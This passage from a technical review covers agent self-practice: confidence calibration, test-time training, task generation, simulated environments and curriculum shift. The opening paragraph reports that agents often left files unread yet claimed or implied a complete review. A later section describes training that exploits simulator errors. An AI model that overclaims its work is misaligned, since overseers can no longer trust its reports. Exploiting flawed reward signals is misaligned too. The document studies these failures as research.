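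Real logs contain only the failures that a person or program detected. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review sets of files. The models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report either claimed a complete review or did not disclose that it was incomplete. A log that relied on the agents' own reports would miss most of these failures, but they would show up in a record of which files the agent opened.

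### Confidence and competence

A model that is confident but wrong skips the practice it needs. How often this would happen depends on how well confidence tracks success, and recent evidence suggests that it does so poorly in agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

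| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Chance of ranking a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column matters most for choosing practice because it measures how well the estimates rank the tasks. If every estimate were 40 points too high, the weakest tasks would still be at the bottom of the list. But these estimates barely rank the tasks, since random guessing would score 0.5. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference.

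If an agent practiced only the tasks to which it gave less than a 70% chance of success, it would skip most of its failures, because 62% of the estimates for failed tasks, across all the models and ways of asking, were 70% or higher. That share was 72% for an ordinary review and 45% when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction to look for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, which doesn't help to tell them apart.

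Newer models are overconfident too. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own programming scores by an average of 20 points. In one case, two models recognized that the work had gone badly but still estimated their scores at about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. The estimates were too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, every model lowered its estimates, but by less than its success rate fell, so overconfidence grew where the models most needed practice.

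Agents in simulated homes make similar errors. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that eight models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and often failed to notice when an earlier step had been undone. Their confidence still helped somewhat to separate right judgments from wrong ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats stated confidence as useful for ranking cases, but not as a probability unless someone recalibrates it against real outcomes. Some models' estimates can't even be used for ranking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an untrained model with 7 billion parameters gave an estimate of exactly 0.50 at the start of every task in one test.

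### Test-Time Self-Improvement

*TT-SI* (Test-Time Self-Improvement; Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide what a model should train on. The method runs whenever a request arrives. In the main experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has to choose a function from a list and fill in its arguments.

For each function a_n on the list, a program finds P(a_n | x), the probability the model gives to that function for the request x. It rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, then subtracts the second largest from the largest:

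p_n = P(a_n | x) / (P(a_1 | x) + P(a_2 | x) + …)

u = largest p_n − second-largest p_n

If u is below 0.95, the program treats the request as uncertain. This threshold is demanding because, with two functions on the list, the model must give one of them at least 97.5% for the request to count as certain.

For each uncertain request, the model writes one similar example with different names, context or wording, and supplies the answer itself. A program discards examples with malformed function calls. The model trains on the example for five passes using a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original ones stay fixed. It then answers the original request and discards the adapter. This takes about seven seconds, not counting the time to load and merge model files.

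| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy with TT-SI |
|---|---|---|
| NexusRaven | 44.0% | 50.1% |
| SealTool | 66.7% | 72.4% |
| API-Bank | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| ToolAlpaca | 37.9% | 43.7% |
| Average | 54.7% | 60.1% |

The small model's own examples were nearly as useful as those written by a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, which raised the average only to 61.1%. On SealTool, ordinary training on about 13,000 of the benchmark's examples reached 70.2%, less than TT-SI achieved with 190 examples of its own. A larger model with 7 billion parameters gained less, going from 81.0% to 84.0%.

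The 190 examples correspond to the 190 SealTool requests, out of 294, that the estimator flagged. The flagged requests included 96% of the model's errors but also 53% of its correct answers. These percentages imply that the model made 77 errors and the estimator flagged 74 of them. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, assumed that uncertain requests are more likely to go wrong. These figures support that assumption, since the model made errors on 39% of the uncertain requests and 3% of the others.

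However, an accuracy of 66.7% implies about 98 errors in total. The estimator uses only function names, so the missing errors may be cases where the model chose the right function but gave it the wrong arguments. If so, the estimator could class the model as certain even when it makes such a mistake.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from selecting uncertain requests. Training on the 190 uncertain requests alone raised SealTool accuracy from 66.4% to 72.4%, and training on the other 104 alone raised it to 70.1%. Both gains amount to about one more correct answer for every ten updates. Because the model returns to its original weights after each request, the two gains should together bring accuracy to about 76%, but training on all 294 requests reached only 73.5%. These results are too inconsistent to show that uncertain requests are better to train on, although skipping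 the others saves a third of the updates.

### Saving uncertain requests for idle time

TT-SI makes a user wait while the model trains. An agent could instead save the requests it is uncertain about and practice on them overnight. It would then have time to write many examples for each request and check the answers by running code or consulting a stronger model.

The update would also have to last, since the agent has already answered the original request. A wrong answer in a self-written example could then affect every later request, and training for one kind of request could make the model worse at another. TT-SI limits both problems by discarding the adapter after each request. It also trains on a close variant of the request it is about to answer, whereas overnight practice helps only if tomorrow's requests resemble today's. Acikgoz and colleagues did not test permanent updates, so their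 gains are weak evidence of what one would achieve.

Saved requests would at least keep practice close to what people ask for. Type i's share of the saved requests would be proportional to p_i times the chance that the estimator flags a request of that type. The pool would exclude tasks that nobody requests, but it would also miss common tasks that the model confidently gets wrong.

### Selecting answers instead of questions

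Unlike TT-SI, which uses low confidence to select questions, other methods use high confidence to select answers. In *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training* (Moradi, Mudur and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 2 to 16 answers to a math question, and a verifier, a separate model trained to judge math, scores them. The first model trains on the highest-scoring answer if its score is at least 0.99 and otherwise skips the question.

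This threshold protects the model from training on bad answers, but it also removes many of the questions the model finds hardest. For a set of difficult competition problems, Moradi and colleagues had to lower it to 0.9 because 0.99 would have discarded the vast majority of the samples. An agent could combine the two approaches by choosing questions it is unsure about and training only on answers that pass a check. It would still need another source of answers for questions it fails on every attempt.

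Most of the reported improvement comes from choosing among answers. On grade-school math problems, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 40.2% before training. Letting the verifier pick the best of 16 answers raised this to 71.5%, and training added only one more point. With two answers, the score was 52.3%, and training added 3.6 points. Moradi and colleagues warn that their verifier is specialized for math and may be unreliable on other kinds of task.

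### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

In *reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards*, an attempt scores 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. As *ASTRA* (2026) explains, if all the attempts get the same score, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

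Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The average score is s, so a success is 1 − s above average and a failure is s below. The variance of the score is

s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

The same quantity determines how much the model learns. Let g_1 be the average change in the weights that would make a successful attempt more likely, and g_0 the same for a failed attempt. If each attempt counts in proportion to its distance from the average, the expected update is

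s(1 − s)g_1 − (1 − s)s g_0 = s(1 − s)(g_1 − g_0)

For a given difference between g_1 and g_0, the update is largest at s = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as s approaches 0 or 1. Some versions of the method also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This changes the factor to roughly the square root of s(1 − s), which still peaks at 0.5.

With eight attempts, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail is s⁸ + (1 − s)⁸:

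| Success rate s | Variance s(1 − s) | Chance that all eight attempts score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |

Developers already select tasks that their model solves only some of the time. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 3,200 tasks from a pool of 38,000 generated ones, all of which its model had solved between one and five times in eight attempts. Leaving out tasks with six or seven successes favors harder tasks, which is sensible because success rates rise during training. *ASTRA* drops groups of attempts that all receive the same score and keeps generating attempts until it has a full batch of useful ones.

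An agent has to attempt a task to measure its success rate, s. Before starting work on Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, so a filter that used its estimates would reject nearly all the tasks as too easy. An idle agent has time for many attempts, which also makes hard tasks more useful. At s = 0.05, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is less than 4%. If s is zero, more attempts won't help, and the agent needs an easier version of the task or an example of how to do it.

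Like competence progress, s(1 − s) measures only how much a model can learn from a task and leaves out p.

### Keeping generated tasks possible and realistic

A model that writes tasks from a description of a calendar app may ask an agent to delete a meeting that doesn't exist. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called AutoPlay. One model first explores each app, using summaries of its earlier visits to look for new screens and features. Another model then writes tasks based on what the first one found, following guidelines about the kinds of task to produce, such as creating, editing or deleting items.

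To test this, researchers generated 5,000 Android tasks with each of four methods. An existing agent attempted the tasks, a verifier model picked out the successful attempts, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate them. Before this training, the model succeeded on 19.5% of tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark.

| How the model wrote tasks | Generated tasks completed | AndroidWorld success after training |
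|---|---|---|
| From app descriptions, without exploring | 21.3% | 28.8% |
| By chaining short subtasks as it went | 56.4% | 21.6% |
| AutoPlay without guidelines | 43.5% | 26.7% |
| AutoPlay | 46.0% | 38.2% |

Of the four methods, chaining subtasks produced tasks with the highest completion rate, and therefore the most attempts to learn from, but training on them hardly improved the model. Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being easier and less varied. An agent that chose practice tasks only by whether it could complete them would have picked the worst method.

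The AutoPlay paper also compares its generated tasks with two benchmarks that it treats as examples of natural use. The mix was broadly similar, but on desktop computers AutoPlay had trouble producing tasks that involve several apps, the command line or web searches. Filtering can add another mismatch, because the tasks that survive it may not match p even if the generated tasks do. Of about 20,000 Android tasks in the full dataset, only about 8,000 led to successful attempts that a model could learn from. The agent that made the attempts was bad at fine text editing, date pickers and moving between apps, and the model trained on its successes was weak in the same areas.

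DIVE, Chen and colleagues' system, uses the tools first and writes the task afterwards, reversing the usual order. It randomly picks a topic (such as a particular drug), 15 to 50 tools, and a few example questions. A model calls some of the tools, and a second step turns the results into a question and an answer that the results support. The system repeats this three times, gathering more evidence and revising the question each round. The recorded calls show that a solution exists, and the tool outputs provide an answer to check against, but neither is evidence that anyone would ask the question. The example questions make the wording and structure more realistic, but because the topics and tools are chosen at random, how often they appear doesn't reflect how often people need them.

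*ASTRA* relies more on rewriting and filtering. A model writes tasks for a set of tools, then produces versions with different wording, extra requirements or a different kind of user, such as a novice or an expert. To limit distribution drift, each version must stay in the same language and keep the original intent. The system then scores every task for clarity, realism and whether it needs tools, and discards those that fall below a threshold on any of the three. During reinforcement learning, it adds irrelevant tools to each task, so the agent has to find the useful ones.

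These rules keep rewritten tasks close to the originals, but a model wrote the originals too. A filter for realism can remove implausible requests without correcting how often each kind of plausible request appears. If 90% of the tasks were about booking flights, they could all pass the filter even if users mostly wanted help with spreadsheets.

### When narrow practice makes an agent worse

Chen and colleagues provide evidence that training on a narrow set of generated tasks can damage a model's other abilities, an effect called *negative transfer*. They compared several models built from the same base model, Qwen3-8B. One, WebExplorer-8B, had trained on research tasks that use web search and browsing. It scored 50.0% on GAIA, a benchmark where those tools are useful, compared with 22.4% for the base model. But it averaged 5.8 points below the base model on four benchmarks with specialized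 tools.

Nearly all of that loss came from MedAgentBench, which tests work with electronic health records. WebExplorer-8B scored 17.8% there, compared with 38.4% for the base model. It gained 2 points on one of the other three benchmarks and lost 3.8 and 0.6 points on the other two. SWE-Dev-8B had practiced something very different, software engineering, and its score on software tasks rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. But its score also fell to 14.2% on MedAgentBench, which tests a kind of work that neither model had practiced.

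The models differ in more than the variety of their tasks, so Chen and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They kept one training set at 12,000 tasks but expanded its tools from one specialist field to four. They expanded another from 12,000 to 48,000 tasks but limited it to searching and browsing. The varied set gave better results on unfamiliar benchmarks with a quarter of the data. Adding more search tasks mainly improved the routines the model was already practicing, and could leave it further behind on most of the unfamiliar benchmarks.

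## Practicing in simulated environments built from recorded experience

An agent that practices on a user's real accounts might delete a file or place an order, and it can't always undo the damage. Real environments can also be slow and awkward to reset. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on WebArena, a set of working websites for testing agents. They could run only four sessions at a time and restarted the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks. On a physical robot, a failed attempt takes time and adds wear, and a person may have to put things back. Many agents therefore practice in a copy of the environment, where they can run many attempts at once and start each from a clean state.

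A simulation built from recorded experience can be wrong about what an action does, so an agent's success rate in the simulation may differ from its success rate in real use. How much this matters depends on how designers build the simulation, how long each practice attempt is, and how strongly training optimizes the agent's score in it.

### Ways to make the copy

Designers can reconstruct a scene in a physics simulator, with models of the robot and the objects. They can also train a world model on recorded experience. For a robot, the world model may be a network that generates video of what the camera would show after each action. For a software agent, it may be a language model that takes the agent's action and generates the page or message the real software would return. A third option is to have a coding agent write a working program, such as a small calendar app with its own database,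 along with a checker for the result.

A language model simulating an environment has to work out the current state from the text so far, whereas a program stores its state, so a deleted meeting stays deleted. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulate to Generalize* that one earlier simulator saved its response to each request and returned it whenever the agent repeated the request. An agent that viewed a shopping cart, removed an item and looked again would still find the item there. Their simulator instead reads the history of earlier requests. A program checks the format of each response, and a language model then checks whether the response fits that history.

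The advantage of this approach is breadth. Starting from twelve domain names, such as finance and travel, Lee and colleagues generated 65 imaginary applications with 1,062 functions, without writing any of the software behind them. But their simulator is also given the agent's task, so it may return useful results more often than real software would, although its instructions require it to include some irrelevant items in every list.

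Programs with checkers are harder to build but easier to trust. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes checkers that inspect the files, databases and application state an attempt leaves behind. *MintAct* (2026) begins with capabilities that appear in real interaction records, then has a coding agent write environments and tasks until the tasks are solvable. However, the same language model judge evaluates success in these environments and scores the final tests, so the tests would not reveal failed attempts that the judge wrongly accepts.

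### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step of a simulation is right with probability a, and errors are independent. A rollout of H steps is then entirely right with probability a^H. With a = 0.95, a 5-step rollout is entirely right 77% of the time and a 20-step rollout only 36%. For the 20-step rollout to be as reliable as the 5-step one, each step would have to be right 98.7% of the time.

A world model bases each new prediction on its previous ones, so its errors aren't independent, and an early mistake can cause later ones. But many mistakes are harmless. If a simulated kitchen has the wrong number of plates, a robot can still practice opening the fridge.

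Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested how much these errors matter. They trained language models to simulate text environments from recorded interactions, had seven agents attempt tasks in the simulations, and then replayed the agents' actions in the original environments. The table shows averages across the agents for one simulator.

| Environment | Next step predicted exactly | Success in the original environment | Success when replaying simulated actions |
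|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

TextWorld's low score in the first column is misleading because the same situation can have many correct descriptions, and the test accepts only one. The drop in WebShop is more serious because the simulator has to invent search results, and an agent that picks an invented product can't buy it in the original store. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's success rate on replay rose from 56% of its normal rate to nearly 100%.

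Some errors were much larger than these averages suggest. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated attempt, but only 69% of those successes worked on replay. Training on the other 31% would have rewarded actions that fail. The simulator had learned from recordings of GPT-4o, and weaker agents often took actions that were rare in those recordings. In a separate test on SciWorld, training the simulator on recordings from four agents instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's replayed success from 49% to 81% of its normal rate. This matters for self-practice because an agent working on a weak skill will make mistakes that a competent agent's recordings rarely contain.

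Video world models have the same problem. *PAN* (2025) reports that every model in its comparison became less consistent as rollouts got longer, and that good single steps did not guarantee a stable rollout.

### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training can turn a rare simulator error into a common one. Suppose a robot can grip a mug in 100 ways, of which 99 work half the time and one never works. If a simulator is right about the 99 but shows the last one always succeeding, a robot that trains in it will learn to use that grip every time. Its success rate will then fall to zero in a real kitchen, even though it rises to 100% in the simulator.

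*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition. Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its expected reward in the simulator. The simulator is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, the simulator ranks a worse policy above a better one. The paper proves that, over large enough sets of policies, every simulator must either reproduce the real ranking exactly or reverse the order of at least one pair, unless it is useless and gives every policy the same score. A crude simulator that treats only some unequal policies as equally good will therefore also reverse the order of others.

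The theorem doesn't imply that training will find a reversed pair, or that the loss will be large if it does. But experiments show that exploitation can be severe. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot learned to assemble a nut using rewards from a model that judged images of its attempts. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. The scoring was wrong in that case, but the physics can be wrong too. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a world model that generates video of a successful grasp when the same actions fail in reality.

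### Short rollouts from real states

An older remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from situations that actually occurred. Sutton's Dyna mixed simulated steps with real ones, and Lin argued for starting from visited states. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) later combined short rollouts with starting points from real data. If a recorded attempt lasted 20 steps, the program might take the state at step 12 and simulate only the next five. At 95% accuracy per step, all five would be correct 77% of the time, and the first twelve would add no error because they really happened.

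*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that practical versions train on a mixture of imagined and real steps, often with five to twenty imagined steps for each real one. The real steps limit the effect of the model's errors. But a five-step rollout doesn't show whether a long task succeeds, so the learner needs a separate estimate of future reward, which can also be wrong.

Jiang and colleagues apply a version of this idea to robots. They start some imagined rollouts near critical moments, especially states where the current policy failed, so the world model doesn't have to generate everything that led up to them. After an initial period of training, they also update the world model with new attempts by the improved policy. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that used the same number of recorded attempts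 but treated its world model as an ordinary simulator reached 50.9%. On the longest tasks, the earlier method left the success rate at 13.8%, while Jiang and colleagues raised it to 35.8%. Their world model also generated more accurate video, so shorter rollouts explain only part of the difference.

Another approach is to keep the long rollouts but reduce the influence on the policy of those that seem unreliable. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate how unreliable each imagined rollout is and weights it accordingly. This works only for the kinds of error that the separate model can detect.

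### Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real

The robot system from Wang and colleagues, which keeps its skills as programs, starts from a dataset of recordings of 193 tasks. A language-model agent picks useful tasks, watches three to eight recordings of each and builds a related task in a physics simulator, with a limit of seven and a half minutes per task. The simulated task often resembles the recorded one only loosely. For example, rolling up towels became folding a towel once. Fifteen of the 22 practice tasks came from this process or resemble tasks in the dataset, and the other seven from an existing benchmark.

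During practice in the simulator, one agent gets only what the robot's cameras and sensors would show. A second agent with the same model and skills also gets the exact positions of objects, which a real room doesn't provide. If the second succeeds where the first fails, the problem is probably in how the first agent perceives the scene or chooses its skills. If both fail, the skill itself may be faulty. Another model compares the two attempts with the original recordings and suggests a repair. After five rounds, the full system succeeded in 78.2% of simulated tests. Without either the second agent or the video comparison, it succeeded in about 51%.

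A lifting skill commanded the arm to rise 6 cm and reported that it had, but the arm rose only 4.6 to 5.1 cm. The repaired skill measures how far the object has moved. In tests on four tasks, 12 of 13 lifts failed before the repair and all 11 succeeded afterwards. This kind of repair is likely to transfer to real tasks because it relies on measurement instead of a detail of the simulated physics.

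The largest single improvement, from 43.2% to 73.6%, followed a change to the agent's instructions, which now told it to track its remaining budget and act on what it knew instead of repeatedly asking for another look. Some of that gain may be specific to the limits Wang and colleagues set on each attempt, although the physical tests had limits too.

The final 95.0% success rate in simulation was measured with starting positions that varied within the same narrow range as during practice. For example, rigid objects were shifted by up to 3 cm by default. All 30 physical trials succeeded, and the table compares them with the closest simulated tasks. CaP-Agent0, an existing agent that writes robot programs, used a stronger language model here but did not have this practice.

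| Physical task | Closest simulated task | Simulated success | Physical success | CaP-Agent0, simulated | CaP-Agent0, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a ball in a drawer and close it | Close a drawer | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Fold a towel | Fold a towel | 3/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 |
| Pass a bowl from hand to hand | Transfer an object | 9/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 |

The physical towel test was easier than the simulated one. It required a roughly halved towel with parallel sides, while the simulated test also checked the positions of the corners and the height of the folded layer. CaP-Agent0 made a similar jump, from no successes in simulation to nine out of ten in the physical test, so the towel result is not evidence of unusually good transfer.

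The drawer and bowl results are more impressive. CaP-Agent0, using the same language model as Wang and colleagues' robot, completed only three of the 30 physical trials. But the two systems differ in more than practice, and Wang and colleagues did not test their own system on the physical robot before it practiced. The trials therefore show that skills developed in simulation can work in reality, but not how much of the success came from practice. Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

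### Sleep-Time Evolving

Wang and colleagues' robot practiced on tasks from its designers' dataset. An agent that works for one person could instead build its practice from that person's requests. Liu, He and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and the company StepFun, proposed this in 2026 and called it *Sleep-Time Evolving*.

During the day, the agent records its interactions with the user. At night, the system uses these records to model the user's setting, builds practice environments with checkable outcomes, and trains the agent in them by reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent booked a meeting over a school pickup because it looked at only one of the user's two calendars. The system might build several mock calendars with similar conflicts and reward the agent only when the final booking avoids them. Unlike preparing answers overnight, this training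 changes the agent's policy, so the improvement could apply to requests nobody predicted.

Of the systems here, this one comes closest to drawing its practice tasks from the deployment distribution p. However, a day's requests are a small sample, and the system has to use what happened to infer what the user wanted. If it wrongly infers that the user likes early meetings, it may build a checker that rewards scheduling them, and a night of training would reinforce the mistake.

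Liu and colleagues tested the method over several days with simulated users. They report that agents succeeded more often the next day, needed less interaction and improved on related tasks. They do not quantify these gains in their summary. The work was published as a blog post, apparently without a full paper so far.

In the tests, the agent practices in simulated environments built from the records of a user who is also simulated. A simulated user may have more regular habits than a person, which would make the next day's requests easier to prepare for. If similar language models generate the user and the practice environments, both may also reflect the same assumptions about what people ask for and how they phrase it. The results support the idea of nightly practice, but they can't show how well it would work for real people.

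### DreamGym and the case for imperfect realism

*DreamGym*, which Chen and colleagues built for web, shopping and household tasks, simulates environments without copying them in full. They argue that training data need to be varied, informative and right about cause and effect, but that the environment need not be perfectly realistic. A simulated web page can be a plain list of buttons and links without the underlying code, as long as clicking a button has the right result.

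DreamGym's simulator is a language model trained on recorded interactions. At each step, it reads the task, the attempt so far and similar steps from past attempts. It then reasons in writing about what the agent's action would do and generates the next state and, at the end of the attempt, a pass/fail reward. When the agent succeeds at a task only some of the time, DreamGym also writes harder variations of it, but limits their share so that the agent still practices the original tasks.

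Chen and colleagues trained three models with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows average success across the six combinations, all tested in the original environments.

| Training | Real steps during reinforcement learning | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment only | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
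| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

On WebShop, simulated practice was almost as good as practice in the original environment. On ALFWorld, it was worse for all six combinations, by 5.6 points on average. Adding 5,000 real steps raised success by about seven points on both, enough to match or beat training on 80,000 real steps alone. In these two environments, the simulator worked best as preparation for a shorter period of real practice.

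The WebArena result is less clear. DreamGym nearly doubled the success rate, but the comparison agents had practiced on only four servers, where some attempts failed to run properly and the benchmark scored some incorrectly. The test had 165 tasks, so the improvement is about nine extra successes. This suggests that a simulator can help where real practice is hard to arrange, but it doesn't show that agents learn more from simulated pages than from real ones.

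The zero in the table also leaves out the recordings used to train the simulator, which covered 3,600 attempts for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At roughly ten steps per attempt, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment. Chen and colleagues found that fewer would do, since a simulator trained on 10,000 steps could bring an agent above 50% on WebShop. An agent can also reuse recorded experience without taking new risks.

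Other tests show that some kinds of accuracy do matter. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulator's written reasoning, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8%, and a language-model judge found more factual errors in the simulated states. Removing the similar past steps instead lowered success to 59.2%. Practice transferred between the two web environments, but success dropped sharply when agents moved from web tasks to the household tasks in ALFWorld.

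Chen and colleagues support their argument with a bound on how far a policy's expected total reward can differ between the real environment and the simulator:

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_R is the largest reward error at any step, and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. ε_P is the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. A value of 0.95 corresponds to looking about 20 steps ahead.

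Suppose the rewards are exactly right, R_max is 1 and γ is 0.95, so the largest possible total is 20. With ε_P = 0.01, the two totals can differ by at most 7.6. With ε_P = 0.05, the limit is 38, which is more than the largest possible total, so it guarantees nothing. Because of the square, the second term becomes about four times as large when the agent looks twice as far ahead.

ε_P is also a worst case over every situation and action. If a certain button always deletes a file but the simulator always shows it saving the file, ε_P is 1, however accurate everything else is. Chen and colleagues write that both errors can be very small in practice, but an average score for realism can't establish that. The case for imperfect realism therefore rests on the experiments, and these support it best for tasks similar to the recorded ones.

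### Retraining the world model along with the agent

As an agent improves, it reaches pages and situations that its earlier attempts never did, and a fixed world model may be unreliable there. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a web agent and its world model together, using copies of the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

The agent attempted 1,516 requests on real websites and trained on the attempts that a language model judged successful. The world model trained on records of these attempts to predict the page that follows each action. Fang and colleagues then repeated the process with the improved agent. For requests that the agent had failed, they generated imagined attempts, each starting from a real first page and lasting up to seven steps. They added the attempts judged successful to the agent's training data.

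| Training | Success on 473 live web requests |
|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| One round on its own real attempts | 38.7% |
| Two rounds | 38.2% |
| Three rounds | 38.7% |
| Real attempts plus imagined ones (WebEvolver) | 42.5% |

Training on real attempts stopped helping after one round, and adding imagined attempts then produced about 18 more successes. Generating extra attempts without a world model brought the agent's success rate to only 39.0%. The gains from imagined attempts were uneven across websites. Compared with one round of training on real attempts, success rose from 21% to 53% on an online dictionary but fell from 39% to 27% on GitHub. These figures are rough because each site had only about 40 to 46 requests.

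Retraining made the world model better, but mostly for the next page. GPT-4o scored the overall quality of its predictions from 0 to 100:

| Steps ahead | First world model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 46.6 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 45.3 |
| 4 or more | 37.7 | 45.3 |

Retraining used more data as well as newer data, so these scores don't show how much it helped to keep the model up to date with the agent. Fang and colleagues also did not train an agent on imagined attempts from the first world model, which would have been the most direct test of retraining.

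Fang and colleagues argue that invented pages do little harm during training, and may even help by adding variety, because the agent has to learn what to do, not what each page will contain. Jiang and colleagues treat invented outcomes as the main danger. They may disagree because their agents learn differently. Fang and colleagues' agent imitated one filtered batch of imagined attempts, so it had little opportunity to search for the world model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the policy toward whatever earns a reward, including actions that earn one only because the world model is wrong. This would also explain why a world model can be good enough for one round of practice but unsafe to use every night without an update.

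### Transfer to the real environment

Jiang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of transfer to physical robots, because they tested the same policy before and after imagined practice. On a Franka Emika Panda arm, successes across three tasks rose from 46 to 72 out of 90 trials. On a noisier arm, an AgileX Piper, they rose from 14 to 26 out of 90, so the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time. The Piper's best result came with a stronger starting policy, whose success rate rose from 34.4% to 56.7%.

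Fang and colleagues' results on live websites are good evidence that imagined practice can help software agents in real use. Lee and colleagues found that it can also transfer to unfamiliar software. After training on their imaginary applications, models improved by up to 50.0% on AppWorld and 36.7% on OfficeBench, two benchmarks whose applications did not appear in the training data. These gains show that models can learn from simulated practice, but not that an agent could have taught itself, because the models imitated a stronger agent's simulated attempts.

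These experiments show that practice in an imperfect copy can improve success in the real environment, especially when recordings cover similar situations and rollouts are short or start from real observations. A higher score in the copy doesn't necessarily mean a higher score in use, because a policy can raise its score in the copy by exploiting the copy's errors. The experiments also used fixed sets of tasks, so they provide little evidence about performance on the mix of requests in ordinary use. Even an accurate simulator can mislead an agent if hard cases are much more common in it than in reality. Only Liu and colleagues studied practice over successive days, and their users were simulated.

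## Why practicing mostly hard cases can produce the wrong policy

An agent can learn the wrong behavior even in a perfectly accurate simulator. Suppose a self-driving car practices on roads that may have black ice, which is nearly impossible to see. Ice causes many of its accidents, so if it practices mostly hard cases, most of its practice roads will be icy. The car may then learn to drive very slowly on every road, which is the best policy for its practice roads but a poor one for a city where ice is rare.

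Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*, meaning that the curriculum changes the distribution of the model's inputs. The shift does harm when it affects *aleatoric parameters*, which are facts about a situation that the agent cannot find out before it must act. Such a fact may be random, like the result of a coin toss, or impractical to check, like the grip of every stretch of road ahead. A fact stops being aleatoric once the agent learns it, as when a driving agent detects ice because the car is already sliding.

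### When extra practice changes the best policy

Let θ stand for one possible set of hidden facts and h for the history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far. V_θ is the reward that a policy can expect from this point on if θ is true. The policy's expected reward in use is the average of V_θ over the possible θ, weighted by p(θ | h), the probability of θ given the history. By Bayes' rule,

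p(θ | h) is proportional to p(θ) × P(h | θ)

Here p(θ) is how often θ occurs in use, and P(h | θ) is the chance of seeing history h if θ is true. Practice replaces p(θ) with q(θ) but leaves P(h | θ) and V_θ unchanged. The mix of practice cases can therefore affect the best decision only by changing how likely each θ seems after h.

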